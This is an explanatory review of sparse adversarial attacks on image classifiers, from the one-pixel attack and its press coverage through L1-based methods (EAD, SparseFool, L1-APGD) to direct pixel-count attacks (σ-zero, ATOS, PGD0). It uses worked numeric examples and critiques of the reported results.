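Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, using 150 images resized to 227 by 227 pixels. Here they searched only for changes that would lower the probability of the true class. The attack changed the label of 16.04% of the images, or about 24 of them. Because the sample was small, the rate for ImageNet as a whole could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%.

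AlexNet's accuracy was only 57.26%, so this result is weak evidence about more accurate networks. The attack may also have missed pixels that would have worked. An image of this size has 51,529 pixels, about 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but Su and colleagues kept the same limit of about 40,000 queries, which is too few to try even one colour at each position.

The new label had an average probability of 22.91%. A uniform distribution over the 1,000 classes would give each class 0.1%, so Su and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the attack as making AlexNet's output nearly uniform. The confidence was low partly because the search was designed to weaken the true class without favouring any particular replacement.

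### From the paper to the headlines

The press covered the attack in October 2017, before the results on the original test set became the obvious figures to quote. On 31 October, Boing Boing's *Researchers can fool machine-learning vision systems with a single, well-placed pixel* (2017) described it as a way of "reliably fooling" image classifiers. The BBC's *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* reported that about 74% of test images were vulnerable. Su told the BBC that, as far as the team knew, no network or dataset was much more robust than others. His later results contradict this for datasets, since the attack's success rate on AllConv was three times as high on the Kaggle images as on the original test images.

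The BBC illustrated its article with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle. The turtle was made by a different group, which included Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Athalye told the BBC that adversarial examples weren't "some weird 'corner case'", but his evidence was a physical object that fooled a network from many viewpoints, not a changed pixel. Tech Monitor merged the two results and reported that a single pixel could turn a turtle into a rifle. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* correctly reports that the group's method slightly alters the colour or brightness of every pixel, which makes it a dense attack.

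Sydney Business Insights went further and wrote that the system misidentified the object "in every instance tested", sometimes after a change to one pixel. None of the one-pixel experiments had a success rate close to 100%.

Researchers also repeated early figures from the one-pixel paper. Yuan and colleagues reported that 70.97% of images could be made to fool the networks for at least one target class, with an average confidence of 97.47%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gave the same two numbers. Yuan and colleagues called the dataset CIFAR-10, so their readers could not have known about the altered Kaggle images. The revised paper lowered the average success rate only slightly but the average confidence to about 74%.

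Later reviewers had access to better figures. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports the results for the Kaggle images and the original test set side by side, and adds that the attack conditions on the original set were more limited. The final version of the one-pixel paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in 2019.

### Five fainter pixels

The same three researchers soon revised the method. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, allowed five pixels but penalised large colour changes. Their new search minimised

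0.25 × P + 0.75 × C,

where P is the probability of the true class and C measures the average colour change. Suppose one candidate has P = 0.20 and C = 0.08, and another has P = 0.05 and C = 0.20. The first scores 0.11 and the second about 0.16, so the search prefers the fainter change even though it lowers the true class's probability less.

Su and colleagues compared several variants of differential evolution on AllConv. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9, which lengthens the steps, increased the success rate only from 70.63% to 72.00%, while the average change per colour value grew from 20.32 to 25.71 out of 255. Crossover made almost no difference. They take this as a sign that a pixel's position and colour work only in combination, so that a good position is no use with another candidate's colour. The evidence is thin, because crossover barely hurt the attack either.

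They then ran two variants, both with almost no crossover, on all four networks, using 500 images for each CIFAR-10 network and 250 for AlexNet. The changes are averages per colour value in the altered pixels.

| Network | Success, F = 0.5 | Change, F = 0.5 | Success, F = 0.1 | Change, F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 72.29% | 24.64 | 71.86% | 20.44 |
| NiN | 78.24% | 18.99 | 77.64% | 14.76 |
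| VGG16 | 61.28% | 24.62 | 56.49% | 22.98 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 26.69% | 6.19 | 31.87% | 2.36 |

The paper's abstract combines the higher CIFAR-10 success rates from F = 0.5 with the smaller colour changes from F = 0.1, although no single variant achieved both. The success rates also have the same weakness as the Kaggle results, because Su and colleagues defined success as changing the network's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

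On AlexNet, changing five of 51,529 pixels by an average of 2.36 out of 255 altered the label of nearly a third of the images, and the new label's average probability was only 14.88%. AlexNet must have given similar probabilities to its top labels for many of these images before the attack. The attack also still took a lot of computation, since every variant used its full allowance of 40,000 queries on average.

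### The objections

Hackaday's *one pixel attack fools neural networks* (2018) objected that the networks were weak. It argued that a small change should be enough to switch a network's answer if the network is barely more confident in the right label than in another. The article put the networks' accuracy at about 68%, which appears to be the attack's success rate. The CIFAR-10 networks classified 85% to 88% of images correctly, although AlexNet, with an accuracy of 57.26%, does fit the article's description of a weak network.

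The evidence from Su and colleagues supports the underlying point. The attack succeeded much less often on the original test set, where they say the networks were more accurate and more confident. When it succeeded there, the wrong label's average probability was only 54% to 60%. Su told the BBC that adversarial images lie near the network's decision boundaries. But uncertainty doesn't explain every case. A single pixel can occasionally move the output from one extreme to the other, as with the dog image that a one-pixel change could turn into any of nine other classes with almost full confidence.

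Testing better networks would settle more of this question. An independent implementation, *one pixel attack keras*, extends the attack to newer designs, including ResNet, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. Its results are presented as preliminary, and each experiment uses 100 images. With that sample size, a 30% success rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is too large to rank networks that perform similarly.

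Hackaday also pointed to the low resolution. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and a convolutional network combines it with its neighbours in the first layer, so its influence spreads. Su and colleagues can answer with their ImageNet result, in which the pixel made up only 0.002% of the image. But a test of 150 images on one inaccurate network can't establish their claim that the attack generalises well to large images. They also changed the pixel after shrinking the photograph. Their resizing method keeps only some of the original pixels, so an attacker who altered one pixel of the full-size photograph would have to pick one that the resizing keeps. They acknowledge that other ways of preparing the images could change the result.

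A changed pixel can also be easy to see. In 2017 Su and colleagues argued that altering so few pixels would help to hide an attack. A year later they conceded that a one-pixel change is hard to hide in practice, because the whole strength of the attack falls on one spot, so they spread a weaker change over five pixels. Croce and Hein's sparse attack avoids large colour changes. It also avoids areas of uniform colour and edges that run exactly horizontally or vertically, where a stray pixel stands out most. Visibility matters less if no person looks at the image, but even then the attacker needs to submit thousands of versions of it and read exact probabilities. Su and colleagues didn't expect their attack to evade automatic detection any better than other L0 attacks, and objected mainly that detection takes extra time.

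The choice of test set weakens the original claim the most. Su and colleagues defended the Kaggle images as more realistic, since pictures in practice often contain unknown noise. That is a fair reason to test on them, but the results don't measure how networks handle ordinary CIFAR-10 images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) used the same settings for differential evolution but counted only attacks on correctly classified images. By that standard, the original paper's success rates are 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%.

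The evidence supports a one-pixel success rate of about a quarter to a third for correctly classified images from the original test set, yet Su and colleagues state that one pixel is enough to create adversarial images from "most of the natural images". The measured rates are lower bounds because the search can miss vulnerable images, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it missed enough to bring the true rate above half.

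## Attacks that minimise the L1 norm to get sparse changes

Differential evolution finds few-pixel attacks by submitting thousands of versions of an image to the classifier. A white-box attacker can avoid most of that search by minimising the L1 norm of the perturbation instead of the number of changed pixels. This substitution is called the L1 relaxation of the L0 problem. The pixel count has no useful gradient, but the L1 norm falls steadily as a change shrinks, and the set of perturbations within an L1 limit is convex. Minimising L1 also tends to leave most entries of the perturbation at exactly zero.

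### Why L1 favours few changes

Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 2 on an image of two pixels. The margin falls by 3 for each unit by which the attacker brightens the first pixel, and by 1 for each unit on the second:

margin = 2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂.

Any perturbation with 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 2 brings the margin to zero. The smallest one depends on the norm:

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
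| (0.6, 0.2), smallest in L2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| (0.67, 0), smallest in L1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The L2 solution divides the change in proportion to the weights, 3 to 1, so it alters every pixel with a nonzero weight. The L1 solution puts the whole change into the pixel with the largest effect per unit.

Starting from (0.67, 0), raising the second pixel by 0.03 and lowering the first by 0.01 leaves the margin at zero. L1 grows by 0.02, but the sum of squares falls from 0.444 to 0.432 because the second pixel's change adds only 0.0009. Under L2, a slight change to an untouched pixel therefore adds almost nothing, while under L1 it adds as much per unit as any other change.

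### How the box constraint interferes

The L1 solution requires the first pixel to rise by 0.67. If it can rise by only 0.5 before reaching white, a margin of 0.5 remains, and the second pixel has to change to remove it. The L1 and L2 solutions are then both (0.5, 0.5), so the L1 solution is no longer sparse. With more pixels, the attacker pushes the one with the largest weight to its limit, then the next, until the margin reaches zero. The number of changed pixels then depends on how far the pixels with the largest weights can move before reaching their limits.

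*SparseFool* shows experimentally how much the valid pixel range matters on photographs. An L1 version of DeepFool, an attack originally designed for L2, fooled a VGG-16 network on almost 100% of ImageNet images. It changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average, about 19 in a 224 by 224 image. But many of the new values lay outside the valid range, and clipping them back into it cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping inside the attack's loop was no better. Clipping has little effect on dense attacks because they change each value only slightly.

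### EAD

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. EAD, which stands for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, minimises

c × f(x + δ) + β × L1(δ) + L2(δ)²,

subject to the box constraint. In a targeted attack, f is the amount by which the highest logit of any other class exceeds the target's logit, and it is zero once the target leads. The weight c sets the importance of reaching the target, and β sets the importance of sparsity. With β = 0, the objective is Carlini and Wagner's. Statisticians call the mixture of L1 and squared L2 an elastic net.

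Each round has two steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the smooth terms, c × f and the squared L2 norm.
2. Compare each value with the original. If they differ by β or less, restore the original value. Otherwise move the value back towards the original by β and clip it to the valid range.

For example, suppose the original value is 0.50 and β = 0.1. If the gradient step gives 0.53, the second step restores 0.50, which makes that entry of the perturbation exactly zero. A value of 0.75 becomes 0.65, and 1.20 becomes 1.00 after shrinking and clipping.

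Chen and colleagues also minimised the same objective with Carlini and Wagner's optimiser, which has no such step. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced its average L1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27, while EAD's fell from 22.63 to 13.56.

(The β in the second step isn't quite the β in the objective. The standard form of this algorithm shrinks each value by β times the step size, which in EAD starts at 0.01 and then decreases. Shrinking by the full β makes the L1 penalty at least a hundred times as heavy as the formula suggests.)

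The main experiment used β = 0.001 and targeted attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. Both attacks reached a randomly chosen target label on every image. The EAD figures are for the version that keeps the successful perturbation with the smallest L1 norm.

| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Changed values, rough minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 | 130 |
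| MNIST | EAD | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 1,207 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 | 98 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 | 108,000 |
| ImageNet | EAD | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 | 655 |

Chen and colleagues measured distances rather than pixel counts, but the distances imply a minimum number of changed values. A perturbation that changes n values has an L1 norm of at most √n times its L2 norm, so n is at least (L1/L2)². The last column applies this formula to the average distances, so it gives an estimate for a typical image, not a strict bound. EAD's perturbations are far more concentrated than Carlini and Wagner's, but on CIFAR-10 they still change roughly a hundred colour values or more, or at least 33 pixels.

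A larger β doesn't always reduce the L1 distance. On CIFAR-10 the average fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues attribute to excessive shrinking. EAD is also slow because it runs 1,000 rounds for each of nine values of c, or 9,000 gradient computations per image.

### SparseFool

SparseFool drops the penalty terms and works with the geometry of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores. Near a typical image this surface is fairly flat, so the attack replaces it with a plane and solves the much easier L1 problem for the plane:

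1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores at that point. Its entries are the weights of the plane.
3. Take the colour value with the largest weight and move it as far as it needs to go to reach the plane, or to the end of its valid range.
4. If the image hasn't reached the plane, exclude that value and do the same with the next-largest weight.
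5. Once the image is on the plane, check the network's label. If it hasn't changed, return to step 1 from the new image.

In the two-pixel example with limited room, SparseFool first computes a change of 0.67 for the first pixel but limits it to 0.5. It then excludes that pixel and moves the second by 0.5. SparseFool applies the box constraint while computing the perturbation, so later clipping cannot undo the result.

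The attack has one parameter, λ, which sets how far the plane lies beyond the estimated boundary. At λ = 1 the plane goes through the boundary point, and at λ = 3 it lies three times as far from the image. In tests on 4,000 ImageNet images with an Inception-v3 network, values near 1 gave sparser perturbations but needed more rounds and failed more often. Higher values often succeeded in a single round but changed more pixels.

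*SparseFool* compares its attack with JSMA and the one-pixel attack, which started at one pixel and added more until it succeeded. The runs used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10. The pixel counts are medians over successful attacks, converted from percentages.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Success | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | SparseFool | 99.93% | 13 | 0.14 |
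| | JSMA | 95.73% | 38 | 0.66 |
| | One-pixel, extended | 100% | 74 | 310.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | SparseFool | 100% | 11 | 0.34 |
| | JSMA | 98.12% | 23 | 6.28 |
| | One-pixel, extended | 100% | 1.5 | 102.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SparseFool | 100% | 13 | 0.69 |
| | JSMA | 100% | 40 | 8.73 |
| | One-pixel, extended | 100% | 2 | 167.4 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages JSMA, which was given a random target label even though any wrong label counted as a success. The one-pixel results come from only 100 images. All the success rates count any change to the network's prediction, including changes on images the network had already misclassified.

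SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on every image, changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds per image. On VGG-16 it changed 0.18%, or about 90 pixels, nearly five times as many as the L1 version of DeepFool changed when it could ignore the valid range. Giving random extreme values to a similar number of randomly chosen colour values fooled the networks on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images, so the choice of values matters a great deal. The perturbations are mostly specific to one network. Among three ImageNet networks, images made to attack one fooled another in 8.2% to 28.2% of cases.

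A further test limited how far each colour value could move. With a ResNet-101 network and 100 ImageNet images, the number of changed pixels stopped falling once the limit reached about 25 out of 255. An attacker who doesn't want the pixels to stand out can therefore impose such a limit and change hardly any extra pixels, at least with this attack.

### L1-APGD

EAD and SparseFool look for a small perturbation that causes an error. L1-APGD instead fixes a limit ε on the L1 norm and maximises the network's loss within it. Croce and Hein developed it in *Mind the Box* (2021) after finding that earlier L1 versions of projected gradient descent mishandled the box constraint.

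Those versions first projected each step back onto the L1 ball, the set of perturbations with an L1 norm of at most ε, and then clipped the colour values to the valid range. In the two-pixel example, let the first pixel have 0.5 of room, let the second have at least as much, and set ε = 1. The only permitted perturbation that brings the margin to zero is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a gradient step proposes (1.1, 0.5):

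- Projection onto the L1 ball subtracts 0.3 from both entries, which gives (0.8, 0.2). Clipping then reduces the first to 0.5. The result, (0.5, 0.2), uses only 0.7 of the budget and leaves a margin of 0.3, so the attack fails.
- The exact projection looks for the nearest point that satisfies both limits at once. That point is (0.5, 0.5), and the margin reaches zero.

To compute the exact projection, the attack subtracts the same amount from the size of every proposed change and caps each change at the room available, choosing the amount so that the capped changes add up to ε. If the capped changes already fit within the budget, as they do here, it subtracts nothing. Most of the computation is sorting the values, so the exact method takes essentially as long as projecting onto the L1 ball alone.

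Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a perturbation with a larger L1 norm than the exact projection, and often gives a smaller one. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, projecting and then clipping produced perturbations far inside the permitted set, while the exact projection kept them on the set's surface. The strongest perturbations are most likely on that surface, so clipping after projection makes them hard to reach.

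The box constraint also affects the best direction for a step. Without it, the steepest step within an L1 limit of 12 would change a single colour value by 12, although no value can move by more than 1. Under the constraint, the steepest step moves the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, until the changes total 12. On an image with random colour values, each has half a unit of room on average, so the step changes about 24 values (the exact expected number is 24.7).

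Very sparse steps would make slow progress in a run of 100 iterations, so L1-APGD starts by changing a fifth of all values at once, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. Every four iterations, it counts the changed values in the best perturbation so far and changes two-thirds as many in each of the next steps. It also reduces the step size when the perturbation stops getting sparser. The strongest version uses looser limits of 3ε and then 2ε for the first 60 iterations before tightening to ε.

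The main tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 12. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four of the twelve networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. SLIDE is an earlier L1 version of projected gradient descent whose steps have a fixed sparsity, and B&B is an attack that moves along the decision boundary. Each attack had 100 iterations, except EAD, which had 900.

| Network trained to resist | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | B&B | L1-APGD |
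|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87.1 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 61.3 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 82.1 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| L2 | 89.1 | 37.7 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 27.1 |
| L-infinity | 88.7 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 |

On the L2 network, L1-APGD broke about 70% of the correctly classified images. Its lead over other attacks depends partly on the small number of iterations. With about ten times as many iterations, B&B matched it on the L2 network, leaving 24.2% accuracy, and slightly beat it on the L1 network. Croce and Hein list L1-APGD among the three fastest attacks they tested at 100 iterations.

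These results are for an L1 limit, which doesn't cap the number of changed pixels. With an L1 budget of 12, an attacker can move 12 colour values across their whole range or shift all 3,072 by slightly less than 1/255. Towards the end of a run, L1-APGD's steps change on the order of 24 values. Each step changes two-thirds as many values as the best perturbation, so that perturbation should change about 36, although the number varies between networks.

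### When the L1 solution finds the fewest pixels

For a linear classifier, the L1 solution is also the sparsest if every colour value can move by the same maximum amount, because both problems are then solved by changing the values with the largest weights. If the maximum varies, the two solutions can differ. Suppose again that the margin is 2. Value A has a weight of 3 and can move by at most 0.5, while value B has a weight of 2.5 and can move by at most 1.

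| Solution | Change to A | Change to B | L1 | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Fewest changes | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The L1 solution ranks values by weight alone, so it wastes changes on influential values that are already close to their limit. To change the fewest values, the attacker should rank them by weight multiplied by the room each has to move, which is the same correction that Taylor JSMA makes to the saliency map. The difference between the two rankings should matter less on MNIST, where most pixels are black or white and can move across nearly the whole range in one direction.

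Colour images add another mismatch between L1 and the pixel count, because L1 treats a pixel's three channels as separate values. Once an attacker has changed a pixel's red value, changing its green and blue values doesn't increase the pixel count, but it increases L1 as much as equal changes in other pixels would. Minimising L1 therefore doesn't favour concentrating changes in the same pixels.

The networks aren't linear either. According to *SparseFool*, the attack's solution is often suboptimal, though it may be optimal when the image is very close to the boundary, where a plane approximates the boundary better. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed 11 to 13 pixels where the extended one-pixel attack needed about two. L1 attacks quickly find sparse adversarial changes, but the number of pixels they change is only an upper limit on the minimum and can be several times too high.

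### Norms between L1 and L2

L1 and L2 are the Lp norms with p = 1 and p = 2. For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm raises the size of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and the GTSRB traffic signs. For each combination, they chose the attack strength that cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level, to compare equally effective perturbations.

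Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity by how unevenly a perturbation spreads its total change. They used the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which is based on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. They prefer such measures because these give little weight to tiny changes, which people can't see, whereas the L0 norm counts every changed value equally. If one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 1 and the other 3,071 change by 0.0001, the L0 norm is 3,072, but the Hoyer measure is 0.99 on a scale where 1 means a single changed value. Duhme and colleagues also measured smoothness, for example by how little blurring changes a perturbation.

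Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. The best compromise between the two was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5. This value was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks, and higher and more variable for transformers.

The two-pixel example helps explain how p = 1.3 can score so well. If the pixels can change without limit, the smallest perturbation in that norm is about (0.66, 0.017). Nearly all the change is in the first pixel, but the second still changes, as it does for every p above 1. This perturbation is almost as sparse as the L1 solution by the Gini index, even though it changes as many pixels as the L2 solution.

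The example doesn't explain why sparsity was lower at p = 1 than at p = 1.3, and the norm may not be the cause. Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD for p = 1 and a different algorithm, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, for every higher value, and they name this change as the main reason for the peak at 1.3. The results jumped between p = 1 and p = 1.01, although the two norms are almost identical. Their counts of non-zero pixels at these two settings show that L1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with those counts.) The study is therefore better evidence about how the two algorithms behave than about which norm gives the fewest changed pixels.

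## Gradient attacks on the pixel count itself

L1 attacks minimise a substitute for the pixel count. Other white-box attacks minimise or limit the count itself, so each needs a way to use gradients to choose which pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack and σ-zero look for the fewest changes that cause an error, whereas PGD0 and Sparse-PGD look for an error by changing at most k pixels.

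### Removing pixels from a dense attack

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by letting every pixel change, then takes pixels away:

1. Run their L2 attack on all the pixels that may still change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of the attack's loss at the new image. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributes.
3. Restore the pixel with the smallest product and freeze it at its original value.
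4. Return to the first step. Once the L2 attack fails, return the last perturbation that worked.

On the two-pixel classifier used to compare L1 and L2, whose margin is 2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, the L2 attack changes the pixels by 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying each change by its pixel's coefficient gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the attack freezes the second pixel, which has the smaller product. The next run changes only the first pixel, by 0.67, which is the sparsest solution.

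Freezing can also remove the wrong pixel. Suppose the margin is again 2, value A has a weight of 3 and can move by 0.5, and value B has a weight of 2.5 and can move by 1. Changing B alone would be enough, since it can lower the margin by 2.5. The L2 attack changes A by 0.39 and B by 0.33. Multiplied by their weights, these changes give 1.18 and 0.82, so the attack freezes B, which has the smaller product. A alone can lower the margin by only 1.5, so the next run fails and the attack returns a perturbation that changes both values. Freezing a pixel is permanent in this attack, as choosing one is in JSMA.

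Croce and Hein tested the attack on two Network in Network classifiers, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 87.9% of the MNIST images, changing a median of 44 pixels. It succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images, changing a median of 11 pixels, but a black-box search in the same comparison needed at most two pixels for half of its successes there. The gradient attack was also slow because every round runs another L2 attack. It took about 300 seconds per MNIST image and 283 per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 2.5 and 1 for SparseFool.

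### σ-zero's smooth count

σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth function that has a usable gradient:

L0(δ) ≈ the sum over all entries of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Each entry contributes a number between 0 and 1:

| Size of the change | L0 | L1 | σ-zero's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
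| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |

Enlarging a change from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.9 to the L1 norm but only 0.09 to this function, so the attacker can use the full range of a value with almost no added penalty. The function is steepest at a change of about 0.02. Close to zero it flattens out, as the squared L2 norm does, so minimizing it leaves many tiny changes, each of which adds 1 to the true count.

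The attack minimises a loss plus this function divided by the number of colour values. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the network still gives the right label, and zero once the label is wrong. The second term never exceeds 1, so every misclassified image has a lower total than every correctly classified one. The attacker therefore doesn't have to search for a weight to balance the two goals, a search that takes EAD nine separate runs.

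σ-zero repeats the following steps 1,000 times and keeps the sparsest perturbation that worked:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest entry, so that this entry becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move every colour value against the gradient and clip it to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks over the run.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
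4. If the network misclassifies the image, raise τ slightly to remove more changes. Otherwise lower it by the same amount.

Suppose the normalised gradient would move three values by 1, 0.5 and 0.2 in the first round, but the first value can move only 0.2 before reaching its limit. Clipping shortens its change to 0.2, and the threshold then removes the first and third changes, leaving only the second. σ-zero therefore skips influential values that are already close to their limit, whereas L1 attacks change them to little effect.

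Normalising the gradient matters most after the image has crossed the decision boundary, because only the gradient of the smooth count remains, and dividing by 3,072 has made it tiny. Rescaling it lets the attack remove changes with the same step size that it uses to cause the error. An unchanged value can enter the support only if a single step carries it past the threshold τ. Large early steps can therefore add many values, while small late steps mostly adjust those already there, unless τ has also fallen.

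The attack depends heavily on the threshold to keep the number of changes small. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, versions without the threshold changed a median of more than 3,000 of the 3,072 colour values, compared with 32 and 20 for the full attack.

The table gives medians, counted in colour values rather than pixels, from their main comparison, which used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 ImageNet images. FMN is a fast gradient attack that works with several norms. In this comparison, B&B starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class.

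| Network | EAD | FMN | B&B | σ-zero | Seconds, B&B | Seconds, σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L-infinity | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 | 4.68 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L1 | 800 | 52 | 34 | 32 | 5.28 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 231.67 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 572 | 58 | 31 | 23 | 178.06 | 5.72 |

σ-zero needed the fewest changes on all four networks. Its lead over B&B is sometimes small in colour values but large in time, especially on ImageNet. (With a fixed budget and early stopping, it also beat three other attacks in 17 of 18 settings.) A median of 11 colour values corresponds to somewhere between 4 and 11 pixels.

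These medians also depend on the network's accuracy on unaltered images, because Cinà and colleagues count zero changes for every image the network already gets wrong. On an ImageNet network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, σ-zero's median was 3, lower than the 5 on the ordinary ResNet-18. The median may be lower because the robust network misclassifies more unaltered images, rather than because it is easier to attack.

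SparseFool's result in this comparison is hard to interpret. On the first CIFAR-10 network in the table, it succeeded on only 56% of images, and the median number of values it changed was 3,072, which is every value in the image. Croce and Hein's version needed only 12 pixels on an ordinary network. Robust training may explain part of the gap, but a problem with the implementation or its settings is also plausible.

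### Choosing the unit

An attack that minimises colour values isn't the best way to minimise pixels. ATOS, the attack in Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, can do either. It sums over groups of colour values instead of single ones, and each group contributes

1 − exp(−q / (2σ²)),

where q is the sum of the squared changes in the group. If each group is a pixel with its three channels, the sum approximates the pixel count. Changing a pixel's green value then costs almost nothing once its red value has changed by a large amount.

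Heshmati and colleagues ran both versions on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-152 network. Minimising the number of changed colour values altered 141 values in 131 pixels, while minimising the number of changed pixels altered 256 values in 98 pixels. Both versions fooled the network on every image, and neither count alone is enough to judge which version was better.

ATOS doesn't need a threshold like σ-zero's. It starts with a σ large enough to keep its function convex, and so free of false minima. It then reduces σ in stages of 200 steps, typically by half, until the function is close to a true count. At the end it rounds the image to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, which turns the smallest leftover changes into exact zeros. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack restarts with more weight on causing the error.

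The paper proves that the procedure converges under certain conditions, but only to a stationary point, where small steps no longer improve the result. The perturbation found there can still change many more pixels than necessary. On a vision transformer, untargeted ATOS changed 211 pixels, while PGD0 changed 170 and an earlier attack that gradually thins out a dense perturbation changed 142. ATOS had the lowest pixel count in the other five comparisons. Heshmati and colleagues didn't include σ-zero, whose medians of 3 to 23 colour values on ImageNet are much lower, although they were measured on different networks.

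### PGD0 and its projection

If an attacker can change at most k pixels, they can use projected gradient descent as long as they can project the image back onto the permitted set after each step. Croce and Hein derived the exact projection for this set and called the resulting attack PGD0.

Let x be a pixel's original value and y the value that the gradient step proposes. The projection looks for the permitted image closest to the proposed one, measured by the sum of squared differences. Each pixel has two options. If it stays out of the support, it returns to x and adds (y − x)² to the sum. If it joins the support, its best value is y clipped to the valid range, which adds (y − clip(y))². Joining therefore reduces the sum by

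gain = (y − x)² − (y − clip(y))².

A pixel's gain doesn't depend on the other pixels, so the best choice is the k pixels with the largest gains. For colour images, the attack adds up the gains of each pixel's three channels, so the budget counts pixels rather than channels.

Clipping before ranking can change which pixel wins. Suppose k = 1:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.7 | 0.8 |
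| Proposed change | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Change after clipping | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Squared difference if left out | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Squared difference if changed | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gain | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The projection keeps B, even though the proposed change to A is larger, because B's change can be applied in full. The total squared difference is 0.81, whereas keeping A would give 0.85.

When a proposed change goes past the limit, the gain equals the room multiplied by (2 × the proposed change − the room). If the change goes far past the limit, the gain is close to twice the proposed change times the room. The proposed change is proportional to the gradient, so an attack with large steps ranks pixels roughly by gradient times room, which is the ranking that finds the fewest changes on a linear classifier. Zhong and Liu used large steps when they ran PGD0. On CIFAR-10, their proposed changes averaged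 about 0.15 per colour value in each step, so changes to the values with the largest gradients could easily exceed the valid range.

With smaller steps, the search can stay on a poorly chosen set of pixels even though the projection is exact. A pixel that has moved by 0.7 keeps a gain of 0.49 even if its gradient has dropped to zero, so an unchanged pixel can replace it only if a single step would move that pixel by more than 0.7.

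Croce and Hein ran PGD0 for 20 iterations with 10 random restarts. This took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one pixel budget k, and the attacker has to repeat the run for each value of k. PGD0 was stronger than SparseFool on CIFAR-10. But when both attacks could change 100 pixels on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, PGD0 fooled the network on 39.3% of images and SparseFool on 49.4%.

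### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD so that progress on a pixel outside the support isn't lost. It writes the perturbation as a product,

δ = p × m,

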